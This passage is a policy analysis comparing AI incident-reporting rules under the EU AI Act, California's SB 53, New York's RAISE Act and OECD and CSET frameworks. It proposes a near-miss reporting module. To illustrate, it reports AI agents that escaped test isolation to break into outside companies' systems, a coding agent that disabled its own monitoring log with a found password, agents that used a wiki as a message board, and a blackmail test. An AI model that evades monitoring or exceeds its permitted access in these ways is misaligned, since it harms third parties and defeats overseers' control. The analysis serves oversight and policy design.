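The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report "serious incidents", which it defines in terms close to the OECD's. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, report to national authorities under Article 73. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, report to the AI Office under Article 55.

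| | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system |
| People | Death or serious harm to health | The same |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
| Rights | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
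| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious harm to communities |

Incidents that aren't serious by this standard don't have to be reported, and neither do hazards. Even a complete set of EU reports would therefore cover only the most serious events the OECD wants to record.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows the duty further. Under the Act, an infringement of fundamental rights doesn't have to be serious to be reportable, but the draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

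This is almost the opposite of what gets into the news. A single wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's makes a good story, so AIM is likely to record it, but it would probably fall below the Commission's threshold. Biased hiring software is above the threshold even if no rejected applicant ever suspects bias. The provider still has to notice the bias, but is much more likely to than an applicant.

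The draft also excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. The OECD's six links include misuse and human error, so providers in the EU might not have to report some events that the OECD would call incidents. If a researcher combined EU reports with reports from elsewhere, misuse could look rare in Europe only because providers there did not have to report it.

Some serious incidents would go to other regulators. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety rules and fall outside Article 73, so a self-driving car crash would not be reported under it, although AIM has tracked such crashes for years. If an AI system that helps run a power grid causes a blackout, the operator reports the blackout under EU rules on critical infrastructure or cybersecurity, and the AI Act report covers only violations of fundamental rights.

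Those older rules are in one respect closer to what a near-miss system needs, because their reporting duties don't depend on harm, whereas the AI Act's does. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption to services or *is capable of* causing it. Operators of critical infrastructure must likewise report events that could significantly disrupt essential services.

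### Alignment with the OECD, and the delay to Article 73

The draft guidance names AIM and the common reporting framework, and says that incident monitoring under the AI Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The European Commission made the same point in *AI Act* (2025) when it opened the draft to consultation that September. The commitment is loose, because the draft reproduces the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident in a footnote but doesn't require providers to use the 29 fields.

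The Commission published a reporting template with the guidance. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the template's five sections, which begin with administrative information and data about the system. Much of the template would convert easily to the OECD's format, since both identify the system and describe what happened. But somebody would have to sort the open answers about causes into the OECD's six links, and the detection and end dates would be lost unless they were entered under "additional information".

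Providers have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement affecting several countries. They may submit an incomplete report first, which helps when the cause takes weeks to establish. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately. The Commission would therefore hold reports from across the EU, and the OECD would need an agreement only with the Commission to receive them, but the draft does not provide for one.

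None of this has been tried on any scale, because the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists full application for 2028.

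*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its duty may have started to apply in August 2026 as planned. But section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the duty covers little until those rules apply.

The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents also appears to be unfinished. The Commission listed it among the documents still in preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the September 2025 draft seems to be the latest published version. The Commission could therefore still bring the template closer to the OECD's fields.

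### Reports on general-purpose models

The duty on general-purpose models matters more for frontier developers, and the delay doesn't affect it. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. The Commission published a separate template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the code's ninth commitment, which covers serious incidents.

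That commitment requires the developer to report when the incident started and ended, who was harmed and how, the chain of events, and the model involved. The developer must also analyze the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach followed the code, anyone converting it into the 29 fields would have to put the analysis of safeguards in free text.

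The code also covers near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three measures that refer to them. Developers must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. If a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer may have to reassess its safety framework. A near miss can also require the developer to update the model report it gives the AI Office.

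A near miss can therefore reach the AI Office, but only as part of a revised risk assessment. No separate report is filed with a date, a description and a severity. The AI Office might learn that a company had seen several worrying events and changed its safeguards, but be unable to count those events or convert them into the OECD's fields.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

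- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

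Only the last of these can happen without harm. It doesn't apply if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it, so Anthropic's blackmail scenario would probably not qualify even if it had been more dangerous. This exclusion sensibly separates staged tests from unexpected behaviour, and the OECD's definition of a hazard has no similar exclusion.

The coding agent that turned off its own log is a harder case. The test wasn't designed to provoke this, and the agent interfered with the company's monitoring. But the company could argue that the agent didn't deceive anyone by using a password it had found, or that disabling one log did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. An engineer could report the event to the OECD as a hazard without settling either question. In the EU, the company would not have to report it as a serious incident because nobody was harmed.

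In California, developers have 15 days to report, or less if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report is very short, with only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The OECD framework has no field for internal use, and a single yes-or-no field would separate events inside a company from those involving customers.

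Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. An employee afraid to put their name and email address on an OECD report would have good reason to prefer this portal.

The same confidentiality keeps the reports from reaching the OECD. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public records request, and the copies that legislators and the governor receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the state may share reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that includes no international organisations.

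From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an aggregated, anonymous yearly summary of the reports it receives. If newspapers cover the summary, AIM will probably include it. But AIM would then record a year of Californian incidents as one or two entries, as it did with the study of 698 cases from social media.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law and shares some of its key definitions, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't cover any of the failures of 2026.

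Both states have also considered how to avoid duplicate reports. California's code lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, even if no report then goes to California. New York can similarly approve federal alternatives. This form of interoperability compares the strength of legal duties, whereas the OECD compares fields. A state could therefore accept a federal report as a substitute even if the two forms had hardly any fields in common.

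### Converting a report into the 29 fields

The framework has six mandatory fields besides the title, which anyone can add. The table compares those six with what a developer must provide in the EU and California.

| OECD field | EU report on a general-purpose model | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Chain of events | Short, plain statement |
| Link between system and event | Root cause analysis | Not required |
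| Submitter | The developer | The developer or a member of the public |
| Supporting material | Account of the evidence on the model's role | Not required |
| Severity | Serious, by definition | Depends on the kind of incident |
| Type of harm | Harm that resulted | Clear for three of the four kinds |
| *No OECD field* | End date; safeguards that failed | Whether the model was in internal use |

An EU report would convert well to the OECD's framework, except for details that have no field there. A Californian report would often leave mandatory fields empty. For example, it might describe an agent that deceived its developer but name no type of harm, because none had occurred. Whoever converted the report would have to guess which harm could have followed.

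Severity is a less obvious problem, because the Commission and California set very different thresholds and the OECD's definitions allow both. If an AI system caused a company €2 million in property damage and injured nobody, the EU might treat this as a serious incident, but California wouldn't require a report because the damage falls far short of a catastrophe. Combined data could therefore include the event if it happened in the EU but omit it if it happened in California.

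A language model could do most of the conversion, since the difficult parts are descriptions in ordinary prose. Neither a language model nor better field definitions would solve the larger problems, which are missing facts that the law never required and confidential reports that cannot be shared without permission.

Perset and colleagues hoped that countries would align their reporting before their schemes started. The Commission has come closest, since it says it aims to align with the OECD, but it wrote its own templates. California and New York wrote theirs for a much narrower set of events. No government appears to have made the 29 fields its official reporting form. The fields that do match are mostly basics, such as a date and a description, that any incident report would include.

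### Which of the 2026 failures companies reported

At least one containment failure was reported to a regulator under the AI Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but filed no report about two other cases. In one, OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki as a message board. In the other, independent researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

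A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there was no serious incident to report. There may have been none even if the researchers are right, because a serious incident under the AI Act requires harm, and an attempt to exploit a flaw can fail without causing any.

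Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed a serious incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv, which was in direct contact with the Commission, later reported that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv is more likely to be right, and the confirmation may have been about the Hugging Face report. Hennis makes a good case that the wiki would not have met the definition anyway, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and any damage to property was slight.

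Even the duty to report the Hugging Face breach was open to dispute. The Act, in the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a model in testing hasn't reached the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The law would probably be hardest to apply to an escape by a model that its developer never releases.

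That uncertainty is awkward for the Commission, because the code of practice encourages companies to report when they are unsure and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that reads the law narrowly still has a reason not to report, since a report prompts questions about what else has happened.

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office did this because the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were not sufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises the questions, which included how many incidents there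 had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

A reporting system should provide the answers to roughly these questions without anyone having to ask. More than a year after the duty began, the regulator that receives the reports still had to ask two of the best-known developers how many incidents they had experienced. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic or Meta filed formal reports on their own cases.

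California's law didn't apply to the most serious case. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, traces this gap to the state's earlier choices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and then signed the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, called the gap a mistake. The vetoed bill would have required reports when a model acted on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which is much closer to the OECD's idea of a hazard.

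OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stronger law would also apply to its competitors, so OpenAI could have made the request largely out of self-interest. The request is still evidence that at least one developer thought the existing threshold was too high.

Outsiders can't tell whether any company reported a 2026 failure to the Office of Emergency Services, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Their information about California comes from a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI on 16 November under its law against unfair business practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's officials admitted to losing control of its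 agents more than 80 times during testing.

California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI may well contest this, and what the state calls "loss of control" may not match any OECD category. But if the figure of 80 is roughly right, OpenAI knew of dozens of possible near misses, while only one formal report from it to the AI Office is publicly known. Most of these incidents may not have met the legal threshold for reporting in any jurisdiction.

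### The G7 questionnaire

The OECD can already reach AI developers without going through a regulator. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). At the G7's request, the OECD designed the HAIP reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code. It launched in February 2025, and the OECD's first analysis covered 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those that answered in the first year.

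The OECD released a second version of the G7 questionnaire in May 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. The OECD had simplified the questionnaire partly to attract small businesses, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more frontier developers took part. It will accept reports until 15 January 2027 for a fuller analysis.

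The questionnaire covers seven themes, including "organisational governance and incident management". That theme covers an organisation's practices and doesn't collect reports of individual incidents. A developer can explain who receives alerts, how staff investigate them and when the company informs the authorities without mentioning anything that has gone wrong.

In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert. A company where that happened could still truthfully say in the questionnaire that it monitors its agents and has people on call to review alerts. Only a report on the event would show how those people responded. Some of the 31 organisations were writing their answers in the same months as the containment failures, but the questionnaire had no place to report one.

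The questionnaire also does not appear to link to the 29 fields. Its second version does link organisations to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, so such links are possible. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, which makes the answers easier to compare. The OECD could use the same format to ask how many incidents and hazards a developer had recorded in the past year, and how many it had reported to an authority.

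Developers might refuse to answer, since the OECD publishes the reports under their names. A company that admitted to 80 hazards would look worse than one that had recorded none, even if the second had barely looked for them. California's confidential channel avoids that problem but keeps the information from other developers. NASA's aviation system avoids both problems by removing names and then sharing the lessons.

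Some organisations that answered the questionnaire already examine what the common reporting framework omits. *Governing agentic AI*, which the OECD published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Eight assess an agent together with the tools it can use, the data and memory it can access and the systems it connects to. One of them, a tiny business, checks which connectors and tools each agent can reach and what the agent could do without a human.

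Eight out of 26 is a minority, and these are the organisations' descriptions of themselves. But if a business of that size can list an agent's tools and permissions before anything goes wrong, a frontier developer should be able to include them in a report afterwards.

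## The cases compared: one taxonomy or several

The OECD's 29 fields have to work for cases involving a grieving family, a rejected job applicant and a company whose test agent has broken into somebody else's servers. The table shows how well AIM and the fields covered each kind of case.

| | Detection | Description | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | AIM recorded the Raine case a day after the lawsuit, but more than four months after the death | Most basic facts fit; no field for a disputed claim | 77 entries for 2025 came down to three cases |
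| Wrongful arrests and biased hiring | Some victims don't know that software was involved | The causes of an arrest fit; no option for groups defined by race, sex or disability | AIM put several arrests in one entry; nobody knows how many job applicants lost out |
| Behaviour inside laboratories | AIM finds only what somebody publishes and newspapers cover | No field separates a staged test from an unplanned event | AIM's entries on Claude Mythos Preview combine several stories and leave out events from its system card |
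| Containment failures of 2026 | AIM was fast once somebody had disclosed the event | No option for software agents; no field for the safeguard that failed | At least seven entries mention the same breach |

The counts were wrong in every case, mainly because AIM creates an entry for each group of news articles. This problem affects the count for a wrongful arrest as much as for an escaped agent, and it would occur with any set of fields. The counting errors are therefore a weak argument for either one taxonomy or several.

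The cases differed more in how they could be detected, but the differences didn't always match the split between public harms and internal near misses. Adam Raine's parents had the evidence on their son's phone, whereas any figures that could show discrimination against Derek Mobley would be in the records of Workday and its customers. In that respect, biased hiring is more like a laboratory near miss than a wrongful arrest, even though it may have harmed thousands of people.

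The fields describe products in public use best, but they have no good place to record the central fact of a discrimination case. Discrimination cases, like near misses, therefore need something beyond these fields.

### Missing sources and missing fields

A fact can be missing from a record because nobody who knew it reported it or because the form had no field for it, and better fields help only in the second case.

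Imagining a perfect form often makes it easy to tell which fault is to blame. In April 2026, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during a test, and Anthropic didn't notice until July. Even a perfect form would have stayed blank for those three months. AIM's summaries of the Workday lawsuit, on the other hand, mention race, age and disability, but its list of affected people has no matching options. Adding a few would have made that information searchable.

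Researchers can fill in much of a new database field from old sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries from AIM, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), another public collection. For each entry, a language model read one news article and extracted what people had done in response to the incident. The researchers classified the responses in 6,893 entries, or 71%.

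Popchanovska and colleagues began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, but had to add four categories, including one for legal action and one for avoidance and denial. The new categories made up 42% of the labels for AIM's entries and 37% for each of the other two collections. The OECD's field for actions taken has no option for a lawsuit or a denial, so both would go under "other". Newspapers had already reported all of this information, but a reported response may be only a promise, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had kept it or whether the response had worked.

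Both faults are often present, which makes them easy to confuse. Georgetown's CSET found that incident databases contained little about the data, properties and evaluation of the AI models involved. It suggested that developers often don't publish these details and that journalists can't easily find them. If the OECD added fields for them to AIM, most would be blank. The Agent Incident Registry already has that problem with its field for safeguards.

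### The case for one taxonomy

A shared severity scale lets regulators check warnings against what happened later. OpenAI had warned of potential risks before GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July 2026. If the warning and the data loss are recorded using the same harm types and severity levels, a regulator can see whether the company warned of the right risk. With two taxonomies, someone would first have to translate between them.

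The OECD's scale is not fully uniform, because each jurisdiction can decide what counts as "serious". Perset and colleagues see some value in such differences, since studying them could show how perceptions of incidents vary between countries. But that works only if each country publishes its threshold, because otherwise readers can't tell a difference in perception from a difference in the number of serious events.

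Databases are hard to compare when each uses its own fields. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC using data from 2024 and found only six compatible fields: identification number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector but not who was harmed, while the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed but not the country or sector. Neither therefore had the fields needed to count the incidents that harmed children in Canada.

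The same two researchers propose a common set of fields in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Of the 26 proposed public fields, they found five in both databases and six in neither. The six include the incident's severity, its cause and the system's version. The comparison slightly understates what the AI Incident Database records, because it covers only the basic fields and not the more detailed taxonomies, one of which deals with the causes of failures.

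A common taxonomy needs a common definition of an AI incident, because databases with matching fields can still differ in what they include. AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines that power a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene argue that this is not an AI incident, because no AI application caused the smog. It arguably is one under the OECD's definition, which covers environmental harm resulting from the development of an AI system. The OECD is one of the few bodies that could get governments to agree on both a taxonomy and a definition.

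CSET's work also suggests that much of the vocabulary can be shared. CSET examined twelve databases and documents on AI harms and risks, judged the OECD's list of harm types the most functional and comprehensive, and adopted it.

The Hugging Face breach is probably the best argument for recording near misses and harms together. At first, Hugging Face knew only that somebody's agent had broken in, and OpenAI did not know that its test had caused the breach. With separate registers for harms and near misses, Hugging Face would have reported a cyberattack to one and OpenAI a failed test to the other, and somebody would have had to discover that they were the same event. In a single register, one record could start with the break-in and have the cause added later.

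Other industries also often use one reporting system for both near misses and harmful events, according to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

### The case against one taxonomy

Near misses and harms need different units, because adding test runs to deaths would give a meaningless total. Researchers can count deaths, arrests or people who lost money, and compare them with the number of users. A near miss in a laboratory could be a single test run, a series of runs or one mistake that affected many tests, and researchers would naturally compare near misses with the number of tests.

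Near misses would probably also make up most of any combined total. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses in health care at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI is at all similar, that total would mostly reflect how diligently companies reported their near misses.

Readers of the reports also need different things. A consumer regulator wants to know who suffered and whether they received compensation, while an engineer at another AI company wants to know how the agent got its password. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems don't accept both safety incidents and rights incidents, such as violations of civil liberties. One likely reason is that people used to commit nearly all rights violations, whereas machines could already cause accidents.

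This finding supports a division between discrimination and physical safety rather than between public harms and near misses. Judging by other industries, the OECD's framework is unusual in putting discrimination and physical safety on one form. The EU's AI Act also has a single reporting duty for both, so reporting there may eventually provide evidence on whether the combination works.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. A family that sues usually accepts publicity, and may want it, but a developer that describes exactly how a safeguard failed could help attackers, at least until it fixes the problem. Wei and Heim note that sharing safety hazards is essential for learning but sharing security vulnerabilities is risky. The containment failures were often both, because an agent escaped by finding a vulnerability.

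Two proposals would restrict access to some of this information. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests that a federal agency, probably NIST, should run a confidential reporting hub. Only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a separate regime with three stages. A developer would have to make a "national security case" before it deployed a frontier system, then notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would also help to change the developer's security and safety procedures. A regime like this could investigate a breach far more thoroughly than the OECD can, but probably few of the details would reach a public database.

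The hazard label is a flaw in the taxonomy itself because it covers both a forecast of falling asset prices and an agent that turned off its own monitoring.

Secrecy and different readers are good reasons to have separate channels, with their own rules about who can submit and see reports, but much weaker reasons to have separate vocabularies. American aviation has many channels, including at least eight voluntary Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport staff.

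Records of aircraft hitting birds and other animals show how reports from different sources can be combined. The FAA received reports of about 91% of these collisions involving commercial aircraft, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems also contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other people had already made. Combining reports this way is much easier if everyone describes a collision in the same terms.

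### CSET's list of fields

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with all reports going to an independent outside body such as a government agency or a professional association. Their January 2025 paper for CSET, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, lists the fields for incident reports. Companies would fill in the whole list, and members of the public would fill in a shorter version.

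CSET adopted the OECD's definition of an incident but separated near misses from hazards. It defines a near miss as an event in which chance or somebody's intervention narrowly prevented harm, and a hazard as an unsafe condition that could lead to an accident. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, but reporting hazards would normally be voluntary. CSET was concerned that requiring reports of every risk could overwhelm the system.

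This definition suits AI agents well. In AISI's test, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. That attempt would count as a near miss, and a company in AISI's position would have to report it. The definition would also distinguish the attempt from general warnings about malicious agents.

CSET's list has several fields that the OECD lacks, including the end date, how long people experienced the harm, and which safeguards were in place beforehand. Developers would attach documents describing the system, the model and the training data. But the list has gaps of its own:

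- "Frequency" means how often people experience the harm, so it doesn't record how often a near miss recurred without harming anyone.
- "Exposed population size" sounds like a measure of exposure, but CSET defines it as an estimate of the people adversely affected.
- The field for safeguards lists those that existed, not which of them failed.

CSET would have an independent agency, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, determine what failed. Its investigations would probably produce better answers than a form. However, such an agency examines only significant events, and a near miss that harmed nobody might not qualify.

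### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim argue that the design of a reporting system should depend on its purpose, which can be to help people learn from mistakes or to hold somebody responsible for them. A system could in theory do both, but few do because the two goals usually require opposite design choices. A company that voluntarily reports near misses to a regulator that can fine it will soon stop reporting. A government may therefore need separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another through which citizens can prompt an investigation.

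This creates a problem for CSET's plan to make near-miss reports compulsory. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and according to Wei and Heim, researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because it caused no harm.

Voluntary reporting may not work with AI companies, though. The US railway regulator set up a confidential system like the one for aviation, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

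Some evidence supports compulsory reporting. One study found that when American companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints about identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer complaints about data breaches. These laws cover breaches that have already happened, so the findings are only indirect evidence about near misses.

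A reasonable compromise would be to require frontier developers to report near misses but penalise them only for failing to report. The law would need to list the reportable events fairly precisely. When American rules were vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied having any defects, and one later recalled its cars for the fault it had denied.

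### A shared core and a near-miss module

The following design is the author's own, and no organisation has adopted it. It draws on CSET's list and on Perset and colleagues' suggestion that extra guidelines could help obtain information from people with privileged access. Everyone would fill in the same core fields, and people who knew about a near miss would fill in five more.

The core consists of the OECD's seven mandatory fields, plus the date, country, system and developer. Reporters can answer "unknown" for any of the last four. The core also needs a new field for the type of event, with four options: harm, near miss, unsafe condition, and warning or forecast. Reporters can choose more than one. The other OECD fields stay optional.

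The near-miss module applies whenever a safeguard failed or somebody narrowly prevented harm, even if harm also occurred. Reporters choose most answers from a short list and have space for an explanation.

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where was the system running? | A test designed to provoke the behaviour; another test; the developer's internal use; public use |
| Which safeguard failed? | Isolation; permissions; monitoring; human review; the model's own training; no safeguard existed |
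| How did anyone find out? | An automatic alert; staff at the time; a later review; a victim; outside researchers |
| What stopped it? | A safeguard; a person; the system itself; the end of the task; chance; nothing yet |
| How often did it recur? | Number of occurrences; number of runs or conversations checked; date of the count |

The field for where the system was running would separate Anthropic's blackmail scenario from a coding agent that turned off its log during an ordinary test. Nobody filling in the fields has to judge how close an event came to causing harm. The OECD experts objected to a separate category for near misses because it would require that judgment.

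#### One containment failure in the new format

The case involving an unreleased research model, one of three that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, shows how the module works. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets during a cybersecurity test. The model broke into an outside company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

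| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| *Core* | |
| Type of event | Harm and near miss |
| System and developer | An internal research model; Anthropic |
| Severity | Incident |
| What happened | The model gained unauthorised access to a company's application |
| *Near-miss module* | |
| Where was the system running? | Another test, in an environment supplied by a contractor, Irregular |
| Which safeguard failed? | Isolation: a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test connected to the internet |
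| How did anyone find out? | A later review of test records, which began after OpenAI disclosed its own case |
| What stopped it? | The system itself |
| How often did it recur? | Three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, as of 30 July 2026 |

Anthropic had switched off the protections against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in such tests. Those protections therefore don't count as a failed safeguard, and their absence made isolation more important.

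#### What the module adds

A safety team at another company could use this record the same day to check whether its own contractor's tests had internet access. It could then search its old test records, because nobody had caught the problem as it happened. AIM's entry on Anthropic's three cases would help that team much less because it has no field for the failed isolation.

Comparing two records would be even more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 also reached a real company because of the same misunderstanding, but it carried on after recognising that the company was real. The two records would list the same failed safeguard but differ on what stopped the system. A reader could see that one model had shown restraint and that nobody should rely on the next model to do the same.

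Developers keep records of their tests, so for a laboratory near miss they may be able to use the recurrence field to report how many runs they checked as well as how many went wrong. The equivalent total is very hard to get for public harms. The researchers who studied chatbots and self-harm had to estimate the number of relevant conversations from scattered figures.

A company could still make such a rate look tiny by including thousands of harmless runs. Counts also change, so the field includes the date of the count. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by 10 September, Anthropic had found a fourth case in which a model accessed outside systems without permission.

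#### What it leaves unsolved

The module depends on someone making a report, and in May or June nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Changing that would take a legal duty, routine checks of test records, or both.

Companies would also be describing their own failures. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, credited its security team with discovering the models' unusual activity. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff found the breach only indirectly, through an alert about other agents. If asked in July how the breach was found, OpenAI could have defended the answer "an automatic alert", but that answer would have been misleading.

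Independent investigators could correct such answers. In its assessment of how its models behaved in these incidents, Anthropic says it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. OpenAI also arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. These arrangements resemble the investigation agency that CSET wants, except that the companies chose the investigators and agreed the terms.

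The answer in the field for the failed safeguard will sometimes be too sensitive to publish straight away. The OECD could publish the other four answers and keep this one confidential until the developer had fixed the problem. But somebody other than the developer should set the deadline, or the answer might stay confidential indefinitely.

The module also doesn't settle what counts as one event. Irregular's mistake affected models from several developers, each of which could file its own report. A shared reference number would let the OECD connect the reports and either count the mistake once or count each affected company separately. Someone would still have to notice that the reports are connected, as an editor at the AI Incident Database does now.

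Finally, the five fields don't help describe Mobley. Discrimination needs its own module, with fields for the protected group and for how often the software recommended people inside and outside that group. The module would take only a few lines to write, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so the most important field might well have stayed blank.
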